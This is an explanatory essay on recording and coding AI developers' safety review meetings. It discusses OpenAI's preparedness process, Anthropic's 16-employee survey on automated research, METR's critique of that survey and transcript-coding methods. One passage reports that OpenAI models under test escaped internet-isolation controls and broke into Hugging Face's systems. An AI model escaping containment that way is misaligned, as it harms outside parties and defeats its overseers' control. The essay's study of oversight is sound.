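# Recording and coding AI developers' safety review meetings

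## What is protocol analysis, and what is an AI safety review?

Protocol analysis is a method for studying how people think by analysing what they say while they are thinking. Researchers record the talk, transcribe it, divide the transcript into small units and sort the units into categories. They can then count, for example, how often a team challenges a piece of evidence and how often it accepts one unchallenged. "Protocol" here means the transcript, whereas in writing on AI safety it usually means a rule or procedure. Psychologists developed the method by studying people solving problems alone, and design researchers later applied it to recordings of ordinary meetings at engineering firms.

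The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, make decisions that also seem well suited to protocol analysis. Before a company lets its own staff use a newly trained model, or later releases it to the public, somebody has to judge whether the evidence about its risks is good enough. A safety review meeting is any meeting in which staff make that judgement. The public usually learns the outcome from a written report, and any discussion beforehand stays inside the company.

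### Talking alone, talking in a meeting, talking afterwards

In a think-aloud study, a psychologist asks someone to give a running commentary while working on a task. For example, an engineer could sit alone in a room with a model's results on a hacking test and talk through whether the low score shows a weak model or a badly built test. Christensen's *A methodology for studying design cognition in the real world* describes the usual arrangement. The subject voices whatever comes to mind, and the experimenter says "keep talking" after a silence. The session typically lasts less than two hours and uses a fairly simple task that the experimenter has made up.

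A researcher could instead record the meeting where the engineer shows the same results to colleagues. Nobody needs to ask for a commentary, because people who work together have to tell each other what they think. For example, the engineer might admit to distrusting the score, a colleague might ask why, and a third person might recall that an earlier model failed the same test for a trivial reason. Research that uses this naturally occurring talk is called in vivo study. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar borrowed the term from biology, where a researcher can examine a virus in a dish (in vitro) or in the living host (in vivo).

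The last option is to interview the engineer a month later. By then the engineer knows how things turned out and may have forgotten the colleague's question. Christensen calls such recollections "highly filtered" and prefers methods that record reasoning as it happens.

The interview produces self-report, which is anything people say about their own work or reasoning in surveys, interviews, testimony or company documents. A developer's published account of why it released a model is also self-report, however careful it is, because the organisation that did the reasoning chose how to describe it. The recorded meeting produces observational data, a record made at the time of what people said and did, which does not depend on what they later remember or choose to tell. Think-aloud falls between the two, because the record is made at the time but participants speak only because an experimenter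 asked them to.

Observational data are limited because a recording of a meeting can't capture doubts that people keep to themselves.

### From the laboratory to the meeting room

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the standard defence of think-aloud in the 1980s. They argued that speaking one's thoughts does not significantly disturb ordinary problem solving, and that the resulting talk can accurately report the contents of short-term memory, the few things a person is currently attending to. Later experiments found some tasks that talking does disrupt. In design research, Christensen credits Eastman's study of architecture as the first protocol analysis. A 1994 workshop at Delft, where several researchers analysed the same transcripts of designers at work, helped promote the method.

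Those transcripts came from experiments, which left out much of professional work. Real projects run for months or years, and real designers have their own offices, notes and tools, and colleagues whose habits they know. In the laboratory studies, team members were often strangers, and the "client" was an experimenter with scripted answers. Dunbar had faced a similar problem in studying science and solved it by going to molecular biologists' regular laboratory meetings, where the scientists discussed hypotheses aloud, criticised one another's experiments and sometimes worked out new concepts. Dunbar judged that these meetings showed how ideas developed more accurately and completely than other sources did.

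Christensen did the same in engineering, at a company that made medical plastics. Christensen followed a 19-member project for eight months, concentrating on the weekly meetings of a subgroup with five core members. One camera stood high above the table, and a microphone lay in the middle of it. The engineers' only instruction was to carry on as usual. Christensen sorted the talk by content and found that 78 percent of meeting time went on design reasoning about the matter at hand and only 6 percent on gossip, jokes and other distractions.

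Christensen also observed that the subgroup leaders met the head of the project to discuss strategy and status. Pilot studies showed that these meetings, the most senior in the project, contained much less reasoning about the product itself. Anyone who wants to record an AI developer's safety review therefore first has to find out where in the company the arguing takes place, which depends on how the company divides the work.

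### How OpenAI decides

The central body at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions. Its duties come from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe harm, by which the company means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route with no ready precedent and needs safeguards even during development.

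The process begins with automated tests. Staff first set the scores that would suggest a model has reached a level, then run the tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Group. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and how much risk remains.

In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of which staff do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the newspaper's report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different people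 are responsible for biological and cyber risk. If so, the detailed arguments about a model's biology results and its hacking results may well take place among different people before either reaches the Advisory Group.

The Group can decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour or a laboratory study by an outside party. When it reviews safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

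The Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the Group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has final say within the Group. Leadership can also decide without the Group's participation, and OpenAI says the Group has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

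The best public evidence that the committee has used its position is testimony that its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in the Musk v. Altman trial, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's nonprofit governance. Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had often asked for more data before a final review. He was describing his own committee's actions, under oath and from memory, and "sort of" leaves it uncertain what a formal request looked like.

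### The reviews OpenAI added in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August, so details of the 2025 arrangement may change. The company's later descriptions still include the Advisory Group and the board committee.

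The rewriting has moved the judgement earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

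Two months later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises it in detail. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. In external deployment, outside individuals and organisations can use it. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The review assesses both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

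Reviewers see different material at each stage. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of employees' work with Codex, the company's programming assistant. Before public release there are more evaluations, outside testing for the most capable models, and a second look at the alarms that monitoring raised during staff use. Separately, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that the company has brought in as embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

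The Advisory Group has a loose role in the new reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, it *may* check the decision at each stage, while the board committee oversees the whole process. The Group has a firmer role when people at OpenAI disagree about whether to publish a safety incident, because it then makes the decision. This is one of the few points in the process where people are certain to have disagreed beforehand.

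### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also makes its case in writing, publishing risk reports in which it argues how dangerous its models are and why the risk is acceptable. The policies behind such judgements broadly resemble OpenAI's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the versions that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed a "Capability Threshold" triggered the corresponding "Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path, and sorted them into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included conditions for halting deployment and conditions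 for halting development.

A policy can set a threshold without specifying who decides that a model has crossed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the policies unclear about who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it was the only company to document a similar position in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning something close to it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were not among these four. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

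These scores are for documents, and a company's actual process may be stricter or laxer than the one it publishes. But a researcher looking for the right meeting usually has only the document as a guide. Anthropic's at least identifies an office-holder whose deliberations the researcher could ask to observe. Google DeepMind's capability levels identify the question under review but, according to these scores, not a comparable officer who answers it.

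### Where a meeting might be

OpenAI's chain of decision is fairly explicit, but neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, mentions a meeting, a quorum, a vote or minutes for any step in a safety decision.

| Step at OpenAI | Written record | Public sign of a meeting |
|---|---|---|
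| Staff assemble the evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | None |
| Safety Advisory Group assesses it | The Group's decision and reasoning; employees may ask for a summary | Indirect: OpenAI writes of analysis "presented" to the Group |
| Chief executive or designee decides | A justification for accepting the risk; published reasoning for major deployments | None |
| Board committee oversees | Reports that it requires from leadership | Indirect: Kolter's testimony about formal requests and a final review |

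So no step has a documented meeting, though two have hints of one. Senior people judging catastrophic risk probably talk to each other at some point, but they could do much of the work in comments on a shared document, or in private conversations before a short session that confirms the result. 日本時事新聞 describes what the stage reviews of November 2026 assess, but not who takes part or whether they involve a meeting.

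Some requirements for the written record are demanding. OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The Advisory Group's recommendations inform this text, and the assessment results go into a formal model report. Public versions can omit or summarise material to protect intellectual property or safety. A recording might therefore add a lot to the published report but little to the fuller internal record of the Group's reasoning.

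OpenAI's assessment of the model Astra in 2026 is one example. In August, the company thought that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet that level. In between, some people changed their minds or became more certain. If they did so in a recorded meeting, the recording could show whether the test results in the published report persuaded them. It could also show a result that the report left out, an objection that nobody answered, or a decision that everyone had already made before the meeting began.

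## What do self-reports miss, and how far do AI safety decisions rest on them?

The easiest way to learn what persuaded the people who assessed Astra would be to ask them. They were there, they know the subject, and most would presumably answer honestly. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how reliable such answers are. The disagreement matters for AI safety because developers also rely on what their staff tell them. In February 2026, Anthropic based a finding about catastrophic risk mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

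### The reasons people give

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. They argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgements, so when asked for their reasons, they work out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and sincerely mistake it for a memory.

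In one of their own experiments, presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality, and then why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected a shopping habit of looking along the row from left to right and holding off choosing until the later items have been seen.

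They also compared people's explanations with guesses by outsiders who had only been told about the situation. Someone with direct access to their own reasoning should explain it better than a stranger can. In several studies the two sets of explanations were much the same, including when both were wrong.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this sets an impossible standard. The effect of position is a pattern across 52 shoppers, and none of them had the comparison that would reveal it, because none chose repeatedly from rows in different orders. Nisbett and Wilson's claim is also narrower than their title suggests. They accepted that people know a good deal about themselves, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. If they are right, a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could probably say which of Astra's test results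 they had studied, but might be wrong about which one changed their mind.

### What people can report reliably

Ericsson and Simon, the psychologists who defended think-aloud, replied in 1980 that the quality of verbal reports depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can speak about information while they are attending to it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might mutter "four sixes are 24, carry the two". The speaker is only saying what is already in mind, which takes no insight into how the mind works. Thoughts that come as images take longer to put into words, but Ericsson and Simon expected the order of the thoughts to stay the same.

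If the experimenter asks why the speaker began with the four, the speaker may never have thought about the reason and may have to come up with one on the spot. That extra thinking can change what the speaker does next.

Delay also makes self-reports less complete. Just after a task that took a few seconds, people can still recall most of their thoughts, but after a long task they recall only parts and infer the rest. On this account, the stocking interviewers got poor answers because they asked about a cause that the shoppers had never attended to. The two camps therefore largely agree about the stocking study, but they disagree about how much other testimony should be discounted as well.

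Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested part of this model in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03), while asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved their performance. All the procedures tended to make the task take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, and an average near zero can hide exceptions. But three decades earlier, he and Simon had predicted this difference between thinking aloud and explaining. A researcher who kept interrupting a safety review to ask for reasons would probably change the review, and might improve it.

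Ordinary meetings do not fit this scheme well. A colleague who defends a test result is explaining, which Ericsson and Simon expected to alter thinking. But the others in the meeting would have wanted the explanation even without a researcher present, so the altered thinking is part of how the company actually reasons. A recording can also establish some facts without relying on people's insight into their own minds. If an engineer objects that a test was too short and nobody replies, the transcript shows that, whatever the engineer's motive.

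### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge even how long their own work took, which should be easier to report than the reasons for a judgement. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published an experiment on this, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by about 20 percent. The tasks with AI actually took 19 percent longer. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for that slowdown.

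The tools in the trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about current AI, but the developers' error is still informative. They were in much the same position as the shoppers, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The accurate figure also came from the developers, who recorded how long each task took. When METR compared those times across the two conditions, it found an effect that the developers had missed.

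METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any single task had taken, which made the time entries less reliable.

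In the raw results, returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the missing people and tasks are the ones that stood to gain most. It does believe that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this partly on conversations with participants, even though it had already measured how wrong developers' self-reports could be.

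In a later survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, METR tried to ask better questions by separating speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person now produces). The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Two value questions that should have produced equivalent answers did not.

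METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, but concedes that they may have over-adjusted or do different work. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public output for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of what they produced.

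None of this gives a correction factor for other surveys. METR knows of only one study that collected both estimates and measurements from the same people, its own 2025 trial. The 349 respondents were also not a representative sample, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR still recommends surveys to AI companies because they are cheap and can address questions that experiments can't. It advises companies to define carefully what they are measuring, use a large enough sample, and favor asking managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

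### Sixteen employees at Anthropic

Anthropic had already used a survey on a higher-stakes question, whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Such an AI might speed up AI progress until developers could no longer assess the risks, or give great power to whoever controlled it. Under the company's policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold once it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

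The company also had automated tests, but they were largely no longer hard enough for Opus 4.6. The model scored 0.61 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic felt able to rule out the threshold only for scores below 0.6. On another task, it sped up low-level code 427-fold with an experimental setup. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore wrote in the system card, the technical document released with the model, that its determination "rests primarily" on a staff survey. It admitted that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model.

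The survey asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions), could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic included others this time. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

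Eleven employees thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible again, with some reason, since several had contradicted themselves. For example, some had also said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, each of the five had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about it on reflection. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 of 16.

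Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold "as defined", and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The same evidence table listed the outgrown tests and an early attempt to track how fast models were improving, though the company had low confidence in that attempt.

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up, according to METR | Implied by the *Risk Report* |
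|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The survey probably made little difference to the safeguards on Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it already met the security standard attached to the threshold. Because the case was so close, it also chose to publish the kind of argument about misalignment that crossing the threshold would have required. The survey mattered more for the published conclusion about risk, which had little other support.

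For biological weapons, by contrast, the same system card describes trials in which graders score what participants produce. In one, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8. That measurement doesn't depend on whether the experts felt the model had helped them. Anthropic asked its staff about automated research because it had no comparable measure left once the tests had stopped discriminating.

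### What METR found wrong with the survey

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May in two versions, one covering the report as it stood and one anticipating corrections.

The worst fault was in the answer scale, where the most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45 percent. If all 16 had put it at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that 0 of 16 thought the model met the threshold. A 40 percent chance that a model could replace junior researchers within three months is hard to reconcile with a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1 percent", or letting people write in a number.

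METR also doubted that staff could answer well on any scale, citing its experience of running randomised trials. It was particularly sceptical of forecasts of what a model could do with better tools when respondents had not used the model much. The question was also too narrow, because an AI that ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction would not fully replace anyone's job but could still speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

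The survey's wording leaned towards reassurance. According to its opening line, employees' answers were a main input on ruling a higher safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Afterwards, Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could only correct answers that overstated the risk. If one of the other eleven had also misread the question, and would have given a more worrying answer had they understood it, the follow-up would not have found the mistake.

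One of the five never directly answered the threshold question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the answer is still missing. METR said the published result counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

Of these faults, METR rated the answer scale, the doubts about calibration and the gap between automation and acceleration as significant, and the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor. It called none of them critical because it agreed with the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Private correspondence from Anthropic, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, had helped persuade METR. But METR said it still needed evidence from outside the company, namely METR's own evaluations and months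 of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Most of that public use came after Anthropic had decided to release the model. When METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in May, it therefore relied partly on evidence that nobody at Anthropic could have had when making the determination. METR says the February argument for that conclusion was inadequate, even though it agrees with the conclusion itself.

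### What the follow-up conversations could have shown

METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges. A summary can leave out the discussion that led to a result, as meeting minutes often do. METR mentions that the follow-up took place in direct messages, so a fuller record probably already existed without any need for audio recording.

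Anthropic's summary combines two explanations with different implications. Asking again corrected the survey if an employee had misread the question, but if an employee became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, then a forecast changed after a colleague contacted them about it. The messages could have shown how many of the five employees belong in each group, but the published account doesn't include those numbers.

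They could also have shown what came immediately before each change. If the first message asked what the employee had meant by a replacement, and the employee answered that they had pictured a model working under close supervision, the change would be a good correction. If the message had instead listed the model's weaknesses and asked whether the employee still stood by the answer, the change would be worth much less. In either case, the employee might honestly say that they had thought it over. The order of the messages is better evidence than that description, because the description is a report about what caused a change of mind, and Nisbett and Wilson's work gives a reason not to rely on such reports.

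The employees' original reasons would also have been valuable. Two people thought that Opus 4.6 could already do a junior researcher's job. They may have misunderstood the question, or worked in a part of the company where this was nearly true. The system card mentions that the model sometimes finished week-long tasks in under a day with some human help, but doesn't link this to the five employees. If one of them had described a project that the model completed almost alone, that would be evidence about risk even if the person later changed their answer. Another employee never gave a direct answer, and the messages would show whether anyone had asked them the threshold question again in plain terms.

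Even a complete record would not have solved the largest problem. Readers could not tell from the messages whether "unlikely" meant 1 percent or 45 percent unless an employee happened to give a number. They also could not learn anything from the messages about the eleven people whom Anthropic didn't contact.

### The August report

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research during the summer, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the update. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the new threshold from the company's July policy. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. The new threshold addresses one of METR's complaints, because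 a company can cross it without fully automating any job.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", which appears to be the new threshold.

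The disagreement had shifted from employees' opinions to how a number was worded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article about METR's findings, compares the public and private versions of the August report. According to the public version, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

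Staff impressions still differed widely from the measurements. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR's separate assessment found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Individual speed and model progress are different quantities, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still wait a week for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

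Outsiders can't easily judge the 1.97 figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. Even a reader with both versions of the August report would see only that the public sentence was firmer than the private one. The reader would need a record of the discussion in which staff settled the wording to learn whether anyone at Anthropic had objected to the public sentence, and what answer they got.

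## How is a recorded meeting turned into data?

A researcher would have to work through a recording of the discussion in which Anthropic's staff settled that wording before using it to answer any questions. The recording might contain hours of people interrupting one another and pointing at charts. To find out how often objections got an answer, the researcher has to define what counts as an objection, and a second person using the same definition has to find roughly the same ones. The work follows a fairly standard order, and early choices can change the final results.

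### Choosing and filming the meetings

The closest precedent for recording a safety review is a study of technical review meetings, in which software engineers judge a colleague's design document. *Changing our view on design evaluation meetings methodology* (D'Astous, Détienne and colleagues) analyses seven of these meetings, all from one 19-week project with the same four engineers. Each meeting ended with a decision on whether the document was acceptable, and the team could not start programming until it was. Because the people and the task stayed the same, the meetings are easy to compare, but they are weak evidence about other teams. *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings* (Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen, 2017), a tutorial on coding workplace talk, suggests about 30 meetings for a study of how teams solve problems.

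They recommend video for groups, mainly because a coder has to know who is speaking, though some audio set-ups can also track this. Unlike a transcript, a recording also preserves intonation. In the software reviews, an engineer responded to a colleague with "Ah, Ah", which on paper could have been agreement, a question or several other things. D'Astous and colleagues went back to the recording and coded it as acceptance based on the tone.

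Other ambiguities can be resolved only with video. If someone in a safety review says "I don't trust that one" in front of four charts, viewers need to see which chart the person is pointing at. If the chair asks "are you happy with this?", the chair's gaze can show whether the question is for the engineer who ran the test or the executive who wants to release the model. A camera that shows the faces but not the screen would miss the charts, so researchers also collect whatever people were looking at. When Linden Ball and Bo Christensen filmed a design team in 2015 and 2016, they kept photographs of its whiteboards and sticky notes, along with project briefs and plans.

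### Transcription and off-task talk

Transcribing a meeting is hard because colleagues at ease with each other talk at the same time, interrupt, joke and use very technical words. *Measuring Cognitive Activities in Software Engineering*, an earlier report from the same project by Robillard, d'Astous and colleagues, describes using a specially trained typist and needing many trials to find the right way to do it.

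Software now lets researchers code a meeting without transcribing it. A coder watches the video, marks where each unit of behaviour starts and stops, and attaches a code to it. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen recommend such programs, partly because they preserve the timing of each unit. But the researcher then has no text to search or quote, which would be a real loss in a study of how people argue about evidence.

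Written discussions need no transcription. Détienne, Burkhardt and Visser, in *Cognitive Effort in Collective Software Design*, apply much the same analysis to chat and the discussion lists of open-source projects. The analysis would also work for the direct messages in which Anthropic followed up its survey, or for comments on a shared safety document.

Some of what people say in any meeting has nothing to do with the work. In Christensen's recordings of engineers, such talk took up about 6 percent of the time. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen advise giving every unit a code, with a label such as "other" for anything that fits nowhere else. Deleting the off-topic remarks would leave gaps that can distort a later analysis of which remarks tend to follow which. Suppose an engineer objects to a test, somebody makes a joke, everyone laughs and the chair moves on. If the joke were deleted, the chair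 would appear to have ignored the objection, when the joke may have ended the discussion. The researcher can still leave out the "other" segments when calculating how the working time was spent.

### Dividing the talk into segments

The simplest segment is a turn, which begins when one person starts speaking and ends when someone else does. But people often do several things in one turn. For example, someone might say, "The score is low, but we only gave it ten attempts, so I'd rerun it before Thursday." The speaker reports a result, objects to how the team got it and proposes a next step. A coder who has to give the whole turn one label will record only one of these, and may well leave out the objection.

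Most researchers who study reasoning divide transcripts into segments shorter than a speaking turn. Stempfle and Badke-Schaub (2002), in *Thinking in design teams*, studied three teams of engineering students and started a new segment whenever a speaker changed the subject. Robillard and colleagues started one whenever the current category no longer covered what the speaker was doing. In the software reviews, for example, one engineer used a single turn to introduce part of a design, justify it and add information missing from the document, and D'Astous and colleagues divided that turn into three moves. Fixed intervals can work better for slow changes, such as those in a group's mood, and some researchers code video in two-minute segments.

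Under Robillard and colleagues' rule, the segments depend on the coding scheme. A coder with a single category for "discussing the test" would keep the invented turn above almost whole, while a coder with separate categories for results, objections and proposals would divide it. This makes raw counts from different studies hard to compare. Segment counts also vary between teams under the same rule. Stempfle and Badke-Schaub's three teams each had six hours for the same task but produced 810, 1,056 and 2,877 segments. Researchers usually report percentages for this reason.

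A percentage can measure the share of segments or the share of time, and the two can differ because segments vary in length. In one 25-minute software review, acceptances made up 16 percent of the coded segments but only 5 percent of the time, because an acceptance can be as short as "fine". A serious safety objection could take only six words, and it would then barely affect a percentage based on time.

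### Building the categories

A coding scheme can start from a theory. Before looking for patterns in the recordings, Stempfle and Badke-Schaub drew up categories based on the idea that all problem-solving consists of four mental operations: generating, exploring, comparing and selecting ideas. They applied these operations to two kinds of talk. Talk about content concerns the thing the team is designing, and its categories are goal clarification, solution generation, analysis, evaluation, decision and control (checking how a solution is carried out). Talk about process concerns how the team organises itself, and its categories are planning, analysis, evaluation, decision and control.

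In *What is happening when designers from different disciplines work together*, Gero and Milovanovic used an older, more general theory. It classifies every remark by whether it concerns a requirement, what the product is for (function), how the product should behave (expected behaviour), what it consists of (structure), how that structure actually behaves, or a drawing or other description of the product. They applied the theory to professional engineers designing a home entertainment system. When one engineer said the system had to be "able to connect to" things in the home, the coders marked the remark as expected behaviour. A colleague then mentioned Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which they marked as structure.

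Other researchers have used the same six codes in many fields, which makes results easier to compare. But the theory behind the codes also fixes in advance what the coder will notice. Whenever the engineers move between how the design should behave and how it does behave, the coder records an evaluation, whether the engineers conclude that the design is excellent or dangerous. The coded data therefore omit the distinction that matters most in a study of safety reviews.

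Coders can instead develop categories from the recordings. *Monitoring Design Thinking Through In Situ Interventions* describes a team that first skimmed half of its videos of software designers to get familiar with the material. Team members then tried out individual coding schemes before the team watched the complete set. Categories developed this way can capture things that no theory predicted. In a safety review, for example, people might often deal with an objection by agreeing to look at it after the release, and a coder who noticed this several times could make it a category. But a scheme that closely fits one company's meetings may not work for any other company's.

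Most researchers do some of both. Huet, Culley and McMahon (2004) drew the categories in *A Classification Scheme for Structure and Content of Design Meetings* from earlier research in linguistics, sociology and engineering, and planned to refine them on cases at the aircraft maker Airbus UK. Robillard and colleagues looked at existing schemes, including one with 22 categories for design meetings, and decided that none covered what happens in a review. They added categories and refined them over repeated trials on one typical meeting, and specialists in psychology and software engineering checked the results.

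In a trial, two people usually code the same few pages separately and compare their results. If one has marked "are we sure about that?" as a question and the other as an objection, they rewrite the definitions and try again on new pages. It is best to use a transcript that will not be part of the study. Otherwise the coders gradually fit their definitions to the meetings they will report on, and their agreement looks better than it would on a new meeting.

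Trials also show whether the categories are too broad. Robillard and colleagues found that most of the talk fell under "discuss", so they split it into eight activities, such as explaining, justifying and rejecting. Every segment should fit exactly one category in the finished list. Détienne and colleagues add that the definitions have to be clear enough for different coders to put a segment in the same category.

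### Flat and hierarchical schemes

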